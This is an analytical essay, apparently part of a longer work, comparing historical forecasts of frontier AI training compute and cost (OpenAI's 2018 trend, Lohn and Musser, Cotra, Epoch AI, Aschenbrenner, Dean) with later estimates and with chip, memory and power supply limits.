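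Lohn and Musser used rental prices, which include electricity, buildings and staff. One of Google's TPU v3 machines, running at full speed, needed about 57 hours to perform one petaflop/s-day of computation, which cost about $450. At that rate, GPT-3 would have cost around $1.65 million to train. They chose low prices to avoid exaggerating how soon the trend would become unaffordable.

The trend implied a model of just over one million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million, by the end of 2021. In October 2022, the cost would pass the $3.5 billion price of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. In May 2023, it would pass the $13.25 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026, US GDP.

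Cheaper chips would have done little to delay the date when the cost reached US GDP. Lohn and Musser estimate that it would move from June to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delays are short because compute grows so much faster than chips improve. The cost would double every 3.7 months in the four-year case and every 4.0 months in the two-year case, instead of every 3.4. Growing from $450 million to US GDP takes about 16 doublings, so the delays come to about four and nine months, close to Lohn and Musser's five and eleven.

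On the same trend line, one training run would have cost $500 billion by November 2024, half of OpenAI's estimate of the world's hardware budget. The world would have run short of machines well before a run cost as much as the US GDP. The November 2024 date is about a year and a half later than the same growth rate gives when counted from 2018, because Lohn and Musser's line passes well below AlphaGo Zero. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the trend reaches one million petaflop/s-days in mid-2020 instead of late 2021.

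Lohn and Musser didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They inferred that the trend had to break within two to three years, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 20,000 that the trend implied. Nvidia's planned model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) would have needed 42,000, which in October 2021 would have been a year behind the trend. Lohn and Musser nevertheless write in their introduction that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. This contradicts their own figures, which show a 600,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2020, or a doubling about every 4.8 months.

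### Counting the chips

Lohn and Musser's second limit was the number of accelerators (AI chips) in the world's data centers. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was 15%, a rate of about 75 million a year. Data centers accounted for 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed they also received 37% of its chips, about 28 million a year. Nvidia reportedly held 80% of the market for data center accelerators, which implies a total of about 35 million a year from all manufacturers.

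They then let each chip work for three years at 0.163 petaflop/s, a speed that engineers had reached with Nvidia's A100. Three years of production, running for three years, can perform:

35 million × 3 × 0.163 × 1,095 days ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 petaflop/s-days

The trend reaches that amount in December 2025, after 14 doublings from one million. Training a single model at that point on the trend would require every accelerator in every data center, and would have to start at the end of 2022.

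The estimate of 35 million chips a year is almost certainly too high. Data center chips cost much more than gaming chips, so their 37% share of revenue represents far less than 37% of units sold, as Lohn and Musser acknowledged. Even at $10,000 each, a third of the price of the later H100, 35 million chips would cost $350 billion a year. Gartner put worldwide spending on all data center systems at $210 billion in 2018.

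But an error of this size moves the date by only about a year. With ten times as many chips, the trend can continue for another 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. At 3.4 months per doubling, that adds 11 months and moves Lohn and Musser's limit to December 2026. With a tenth of the chips, the limit comes about a year earlier. Shortening the run from three years to three months, which is closer to normal practice, also brings the limit forward by a year, because the same chips do only a twelfth of the work.

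The chip count was therefore good evidence that the old trend would break by about 2026. Using it to predict when slower growth would reach a limit would require a much better estimate of chip supply, because at one doubling a year, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by more than three years.

### Cotra's cap and the straight line

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already built a slowdown into her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), though she warned that its inputs were still "very much in flux". It became known as the biological anchors report because it uses quantities such as the computation done by a human brain to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had to forecast spending on a final training run to estimate the year in which someone could afford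 that much compute.

She thought that the most expensive runs of 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million and that this would rise to about $1 billion in 2025. She assumed the cost would then double only every two years or so, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She considered this affordable because large AI companies held around $100 billion in cash each and could borrow several times more.

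Cotra based her maximum on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, from which she estimated that a government could spend 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, because transformative AI would be worth more. If the final run accounts for a fifth of the project's cost, it can cost 1% of GDP. Carey also used 1% of GDP, but for an experiment including all its preliminary work rather than for the final run alone.

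The table shows the cost of the largest run in billions of dollars, with every path starting at Cotra's $1 billion in 2025. The GDP column is based on growth of 3% a year from 2021.

| Year | Doubling every 3.4 months | Growing 3.1-fold a year | Doubling every two years | 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 262 |
| 2027 | 133 | 10 | 2 | 278 |
| 2030 | 205,000 | 282 | 6 | 304 |
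| 2035 | impossible | 79,000 | 32 | 352 |
| 2040 | impossible | impossible | 181 | 409 |

At OpenAI's pace, spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2027, and with 3.1-fold yearly growth it does so in 2030. On Cotra's slower path, spending reaches that level around 2042 and can then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. After that, compute grows only slightly faster than chips become cheaper.

Under Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, a single project could not have taken half of a $1 trillion hardware budget. It would have spent at most roughly $200 billion to $260 billion a year, including costs other than the final training run. Reaching half would have taken two such projects at once at the higher figure, or three at the lower.

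Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of the final training run grew about 3.1-fold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. If the cost of the most expensive run in the data, $3.27 million, kept growing at that rate, a run would cost 1% of GDP in 2032. For unusually large systems since 2015, however, the cost grew only about 1.6-fold a year, consistent with the slowdown that Cotra and CSET expected. The study's preferred forecast applied the slower rate to a starting cost of $380 million in 2025 and put the 1% mark at 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062.

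The slow rate was weak evidence because, as Epoch AI pointed out, AlphaGo Zero and a sister program were so far above everything else of their time that later systems looked modest by comparison. Epoch AI also noted that the largest systems can't grow more slowly than the average for long, because the average would overtake them. Training costs have since risen about 3.5-fold a year, so the faster rate has so far been the better predictor.

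Slower growth also postpones the date when one frontier model would cost more than US GDP, which Lohn and Musser's extrapolation for CSET placed in June 2026. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that the hardware for one model could in theory cost that much around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). Like Lohn and Musser, he expected developers to reach a limit first, because a model would have to be very capable to justify spending even 1% of GDP.

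### Better methods and more compute

Lohn and Musser expected that as the old trend ended, AI research would turn partly away from "more compute", and progress would depend on better algorithms and on models for particular uses. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs. OpenAI seemed to be adapting GPT-3 for products such as its programming tool Codex instead of training a much larger successor. Lohn and Musser therefore advised policymakers to invest in skilled researchers and not simply to outspend rivals on computing power.

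Some experts also doubted that developers could spread training over many more chips. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, and a single copy of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model, occupied 280 GPUs. These chips have to exchange results throughout training.

Developers found better methods and kept buying chips. According to the Epoch AI data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the compute available for the largest models has grown 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of the methods 3.0-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, has grown 10.7-fold a year (calculated before rounding). On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of that growth comes from additional compute. Cotra's forecast of spending was fairly close, but she had forecast efficiency gains of only about 30% a year, which was by far her largest error.

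Lohn and Musser had shown that compute couldn't keep growing tenfold a year, but that left plenty of room for slower growth. At 3.6-fold a year, compute still rises 600-fold in five years. Some of their own estimates also suggested there was room. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $2 billion and occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, which was 0.2% of the accelerators they thought reached data centers annually.

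Their more cautious claim, that better algorithms probably wouldn't fully make up for the slowdown in compute, has held up better. From 2012 to 2018, compute grew more than elevenfold a year, and the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Together, these made effective compute grow almost 20-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold a year since. The growth rate may have fallen by more than these figures show, because methods probably improved faster on harder problems than on AlexNet's.

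## 2018 to 2025: what the largest training runs did instead

In OpenAI's 2018 trend, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. After falling behind that trend, compute kept growing, but at four- to fivefold a year. By mid-2025 the largest known run used about 1/50,000 of the compute that the trend implied. Much of that gap is explained by which years OpenAI happened to measure.

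### More models and a longer period

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated OpenAI's measurement with 123 well-known systems from 1952 to 2022. OpenAI had based its trend on 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, and every 5.7 months (4.3-fold growth a year) from AlexNet in 2012 to early 2022. Compute for the very largest models, a group that starts with the first AlphaGo program in late 2015, doubled only every 9.9 months (2.3-fold growth a year).

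The larger sample explains little of the difference. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period OpenAI had studied, they had 31 models and still found a doubling every 3.7 months, so OpenAI had measured those years about right. But near the end of that period, large companies began to train a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest of the field used. OpenAI's data began with ordinary research models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, so extrapolating from a line through both means assuming that a one-time jump in funding will continue as growth. Without the seven very large models, the doubling time for the same years is 4.5 months.

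The years after 2017 fit this explanation. The trend line for the earlier period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the following four years starts 20 times lower, because most new models were of ordinary size again. The estimated cost of flagship projects also fell for a while, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for AlphaStar (a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II) in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

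Sevilla and colleagues weren't sure that the very large models form a separate group. They first picked them out by eye, and the estimated doubling time of 9.9 months, with a range from 7.7 to 17.1 months, is based on 16 models. The alternative is a single trend that slowed after 2017. Either way, the 3.4-month doubling pace ended just before Wang extrapolated it.

In 2024 Epoch AI updated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. Since 2010, training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year for notable models and 5.3-fold for frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest at their release. Frontier growth had slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, which Epoch AI considered atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate after the slowdown to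 3.3-fold.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available. Researchers could scale up quickly on modest GPU clusters until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, but beyond that they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Language models later went through a similar catch-up phase. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to 2024, but growth among the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year once they reached the frontier around 2020.

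We can test these rates on GPT-4, which is outside the data. In June 2020, a forecaster using Epoch AI's database would have found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, those rates predict between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for a model released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's 2018 rate, even when applied only from GPT-3 onward, predicts 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 times that estimate.

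### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the best-known runs with two trend lines. One starts at AlphaGo Zero and grows at OpenAI's doubling time, and the other starts at AlexNet's 5 × 10^17 FLOP and grows fivefold a year. All figures are in FLOP.

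| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero | Fivefold a year from AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^25 |
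| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | more than 10^26 | 1 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^26 |

A line that starts at AlexNet's training compute and grows fivefold a year comes within a factor of three of every later language model that has a point estimate, though such a line is easy to find in hindsight. AlphaGo Zero used almost 100 times as much compute as the line gives for its date, and that excess accounts for more than six of the 18 doublings OpenAI found between 2012 and 2017.

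Grok 4's training compute falls short of the 2018 trend by a factor of about 50,000. Slower growth after 2017 accounts for a factor of about 650, and the unusually high starting point accounts for the remaining factor of 80. Even Lohn and Musser's lower trend line implies about 5 × 10^29 FLOP for mid-2025, about a thousand times more than Grok 4 used.

The estimates are uncertain because xAI, OpenAI and Google don't publish the compute of their closed models, and outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it uses a range from 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Errors of this size matter when comparing two models from the same year, but no plausible error could explain a 50,000-fold gap.

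No well-documented estimate of training compute is known for the closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, 14 months after its release, though there may well be larger ones. If the old trend had continued, a run in September 2026 would have used more than 4 × 10^32 FLOP, so even a secret run ten times the size of Grok 4 would leave a wider gap than there was when Grok 4 was released.

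### What the runs cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the price of these runs by examining 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest of their time. They looked up the price of the chips, then added the rest of the server, which multiplies the cost by about 1.64, and the network between servers, which adds another 23%. A cluster therefore costs about $60,000 for each $30,000 chip in it. They then charged each run for energy and for the value its hardware lost during the run.

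The resulting cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices gave nearly the same growth, 2.5-fold a year, but made individual runs about twice as expensive. Google's TPUs were the hardest to price because Google doesn't sell them. Estimates for the TPU v4 ranged from $2,200, based on manufacturing cost, to $12,100, based on comparable GPUs. Excluding models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year.

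Epoch AI's newer estimate of 3.5-fold a year, quoted earlier, is higher than any of these. The starting point probably explains part of the difference, because a series that begins with unusually expensive projects rises more slowly. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips' performance per dollar grew 1.38-fold a year, so their cost growth corresponds to compute growth of about 3.3-fold (2.4 × 1.38). Epoch AI found the same rate of compute growth for the period after 2018 when the AlphaGo programs were included in the data. All these rates are well below the five- to eightfold yearly growth in cost implied by Carey's 2018 estimate.

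Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's 2018 post and by then led Anthropic, expected runs of almost that size in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Extending Cottier and colleagues' trend from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million for a model released in July 2025. Grok 4 is above that, but the difference disappears if Epoch AI's estimate is closer to a rental price than to amortized cost.

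The $500 million cost of Grok 4's training run is 0.05% of a $1 trillion hardware budget. The world's actual budget for 2025 was somewhat larger, so the share was smaller. The share is higher if measured by the purchase price of the machines. The purchase price of GPT-4's hardware was 20 times the amortized cost of its training run. At the same ratio, Grok 4's hardware would have cost about $10 billion, or 1% of $1 trillion. Wang's extrapolation had AI projects needing 30% at about that time.

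GPT-4 was already far below OpenAI's trend when it came out in March 2023. The trend implied that a single run would use the full $1 trillion worth of hardware by May 2023. GPT-4's hardware had cost $800 million, or 0.08% of that.

### Experiments, inference and the final run

Epoch AI used press reports on OpenAI's finances to break down the company's 2024 spending on computing. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $3 billion on training. It also spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years" at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion on research and about $5 billion on research and training together. The final training runs of released models accounted for roughly $500 million of that, or about 10%. If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years instead, the combined total rises to $7 billion and the final runs' share falls to about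 7%.

Most of the $500 million went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is about 6% of OpenAI's $6.8 billion bill for the year. At 25% of peak speed, the same chip-hours would amount to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

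These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would make the final runs an even smaller share of the total.

Experiments take most of the rest because a mistake in a long run is expensive. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run. They test many training recipes at smaller scale and use only a few.

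In estimating the full cost of developing a model, Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments and the final run together took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, a range based mostly on models of the GPT-3 generation. OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a factor of about ten. The two measures aren't quite the same, because the newer one includes research that never led to a released model, but the broader count is the relevant one for a company's hardware demand. Denain and Wu add that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, with more failed jobs and waiting. The final run therefore accounts for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

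Anthropic's IPO filing shows a similar division in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million on free use. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. That share was up from about 51% a year earlier, as research and training grew faster than inference even though revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic doesn't separate final training runs from other research, so the filing gives no cost for any one model.

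### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, each full generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. It gives no FLOP figure for either model.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to useful work, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning much more effective by training models to reason through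 a problem before answering.

In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks. Because competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in programming, OpenAI applied them to a smaller model, which was faster.

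OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model got smaller.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and any increase after that would make the whole run noticeably larger. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

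By 2025, the compute used in a single training run was a much weaker guide to a model's power than it had seemed to OpenAI in 2018. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while Grok 4 used about 25 times as much. Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### The single run as a starting point for projections

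The size of the largest run also turned out to be a poor guide to how much hardware AI companies buy. In 2024, OpenAI could have postponed experiments and made its largest run several times bigger without renting another chip. In 2025, it instead made its largest run smaller and put more computing into experiments. A projection based on its flagship models alone would have shown demand for computing falling that year, while spending on research and training rose by 80%.

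Longer runs weaken the connection further because they add FLOP but no machines. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. A run at 10% of peak speed needs 2.5 times as many chip-hours as a run with the same FLOP count at 25%.

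Starting from a single run also makes the initial share far too low. OpenAI's projected $9 billion for research and training in 2025 is 18 times the cost of Grok 4, and that figure excludes inference and covers only one company. A projection that started from the run's cost instead of the company's spending would be off by little more than a year at the 2018 growth rate, by 2.3 years if spending grows 3.5-fold a year, and by 3.3 years if it grows 2.4-fold.

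## 2024 and 2025: projections built from chip factories, memory and power

Most forecasts made between 2018 and 2022 started with a growth rate and looked for the year in which it would exhaust someone's money. From 2024, forecasters increasingly started with the suppliers. They counted how many chips, how much memory and how much electricity the world could deliver, and then estimated how much of that AI could take. For chips, the count comes down to one line:

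AI chips per year = wafers per year × AI's share of them × working chips per wafer

A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips. AI's share of wafers can rise within months if a factory switches from one customer to another, but it can't pass 100%. Once that share stops rising, the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as the factories do.

### From wafer to data center

Making an AI chip starts with its logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. About 90% of the world's most advanced logic comes from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its N5 and N3 (5- and 3-nanometer) processes are successive generations of manufacturing technology. Phones, PCs and network equipment use chips from the same production lines, so an AI company that outbids a phone maker can get more chips without a new factory.

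The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep its logic circuits busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, from the same wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. They can divert these wafers to HBM too, but each wafer then yields fewer bits of memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the next generation will take nearly four times as much.

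Packaging then joins logic and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Hardly any other products need this, so there is little capacity to divert from them and companies have to build more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

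Finally, the chips need a building with cooling and a power supply. Owners can convert some existing data centers, but large new ones depend on the electricity grid. In the United States, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that such delays will slow AI's growth. Developers once needed to rent only a small amount of compute, but further growth requires new data centers and chip factories.

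### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that the chip clusters used to train the largest models will grow at the same rate as training compute, about 3.2-fold a year. He assumed that total investment in AI would grow more slowly, doubling every year. The last column of the table compares the wafers needed for all AI chips with TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024.

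| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Its cost | Its power | World AI investment that year | AI's wafers, relative to 2024 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 5–10% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 25% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 100% |
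| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 400% |

The costs are purchase prices. Aschenbrenner estimated $25,000 for an H100 and about another $25,000 per H100 for the rest of the cluster, so 100 million H100e would cost $5 trillion at 2024 prices. He expected computing power per dollar to improve by about 35% a year, which over six years would reduce the cost to about $830 billion, close to his figure of $1 trillion.

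Aschenbrenner estimated that TSMC could make 400,000 advanced wafers a month, with about 35 H100s on each. The 5 to 10 million H100e he expected for 2024 would take between 3% and 10% of its output, depending on the number of chips and on whether the older 7-nanometer process counts as advanced. The trillion-dollar cluster would need 2.9 million wafers, or about seven months of TSMC's output. So AI could grow more than tenfold without any new logic factories if TSMC's other customers gave up their wafers. Aschenbrenner didn't think all of them would, and after 2028 even all of TSMC's output wouldn't be enough. He thought TSMC would have to build dozens of large factories at about $20 billion each, though his own estimate of its capacity implies about 16. With memory and packaging, the total cost could exceed $1 trillion.

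He considered electricity the tighter limit. Phones used close to half of all leading-edge chips, but a phone sits idle most of the time and runs on a battery, so moving a wafer from phones to data centers adds new demand for power. A 100 GW cluster would need more than 20% of US electricity production. All AI in 2030 would need about as much electricity as the whole country produces, though some of it would run outside the US.

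Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could power the largest cluster. It would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and about $100 billion of power plants, a tenth of the cluster's cost. He saw permits, regulation and climate commitments as the real obstacles. His industrial argument is fairly strong up to 2028, because it depends mostly on redirecting existing capacity. The figures for 2030 depend on AI earning enough to justify factories and power plants on a scale that nobody had yet ordered.

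### Epoch AI's limit of one fifth

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated the largest run allowed by each of four limits: power, chips, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was feasible, and that power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips.

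Epoch AI expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit AI chip production, which it projected would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Logic wafers looked plentiful, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. Epoch AI projected a total of 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030 and, based on forecasts from TSMC and others, assumed that about 20% of them would go to data center chips. One developer would hold 10% to 40% of the resulting stock, use about 80% of that for training, and train for two to nine months. In the median case, that developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, more than four times what the trend required.

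The 20% isn't a physical limit. Epoch AI noted that Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2023, and that Nvidia's high profit margins might let it outbid Apple and others. It considered this plausible but left it out of its main projection. For an upper bound, it assumed that all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nanometers and below went to AI chips. That raised the possible training run to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP, compared with 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 in the main projection.

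Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster of 16,000 H100s needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as energy-efficient, lower numerical precision would double efficiency again, and training would last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

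The next step was to estimate how much power AI could get. US data centers had a total capacity of about 40 GW, and AI used about 8% of it. If the total grew 15% a year, it would reach 90 GW in 2030. Other uses, growing 8% a year, would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW, or a third, for AI. The largest company might get a third of that and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one training run.

This method makes AI's share very sensitive to how fast total capacity grows, because AI's capacity is whatever remains after other uses. Epoch AI thought that total capacity could grow by 10% to 30% a year. With the same 60 GW for other uses, AI's share in 2030 would be about 15% at the low end and 69% at the high end. It would be half if total capacity grew about 20% a year.

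### The largest supercomputer in 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected a machine of about the same size from the growth of leading AI supercomputers since 2019. The supercomputers' performance rose 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally. Their power needs doubled each year, and their hardware costs nearly doubled. In March 2025, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 MW.

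If these trends continue to June 2030, the leading supercomputer will have 2 million chips and need 9 GW of power. Its hardware will cost $200 billion and its buildings about another $90 billion. The hardware cost would equal a fifth of OpenAI's $1 trillion figure for the world's yearly hardware budget, although a company would spread the purchase over several years. Pilz and colleagues thought that money and chips would be available but that power would be very hard to find, since no known industrial site used several gigawatts. Developers might therefore spread a single training run over several sites.

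The 2 million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030. The range is wide because the low end assumes that production starts at 4.5 million chips a year and doubles annually, while the high end assumes that it starts at 2 million and grows 1.3-fold annually.

Aschenbrenner's cluster for the same year has five times as much computing power and needs 11 times as much electricity, partly because he assumed faster growth. He also used a round figure of 1 kW per H100e for every year, whereas Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt had improved 1.34-fold a year. Their 2030 machine needs only 0.45 kW per H100e.

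### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates chip production and how the chips are distributed to the companies that use them. Romeo Dean wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He considered these estimates informed but uncertain, and largely independent of the scenario.

Dean expected the production of AI chips, measured by area, to grow 1.65-fold a year. He expected packaging and HBM lines to double their raw capacity each year, but divided that growth by about 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He also expected performance per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year. Together, these rates give growth in computing power of about 2.2-fold a year. He projected that the world's stock of AI chips would rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end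 of 2027.

Dean didn't expect a shortage of logic wafers before then. In 2023, TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its N5 and N3 lines, enough for 70 million working chips the size of an H100. AI used about 2 million of these chips, or 3%. Dean calculated that AI would need no more than about 40% of this capacity by 2027, even if AI chip production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. His forecast of 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027 comes to 36% of the 2023 capacity, or 20% if capacity grows 15% a year.

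After 2027, he expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the computing capacity produced each year would then grow 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold. He doesn't explain why the slowdown should come so early. With 20% or even 36% of the wafers, AI could still double or triple its share by outbidding other customers. Growth of 1.25-fold makes sense only if those customers keep most of their wafers.

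Dean also expected AI compute to become more concentrated. The leading developers each had 5% to 10% of the world's total in early 2025, and he projected that the largest two or three would each have 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. A leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world total would grow 2.25-fold and the developer's share 1.5-fold. In his illustration, OpenAI uses 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, Google's work on general AI 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%, for a total of 59%. xAI's figure should probably be 9%, since Dean says that it uses only its own chips and gives it 9% of the world's stock. That would lower the total to 56%. The result depends heavily on Google using 90% of its AI chips for general AI, up from about 30% in 2024.

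### The forecasts against the record

In April 2025, Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then and that about 16 million were in operation. Dean's forecast was between the two, though it was an easy test because he was predicting only months ahead. Growth since then has been somewhat faster than he expected. At the 2.6-fold yearly pace that Epoch AI measured, 20 million H100e would become 52 million by the end of 2026, compared with the 40 million Dean expected.

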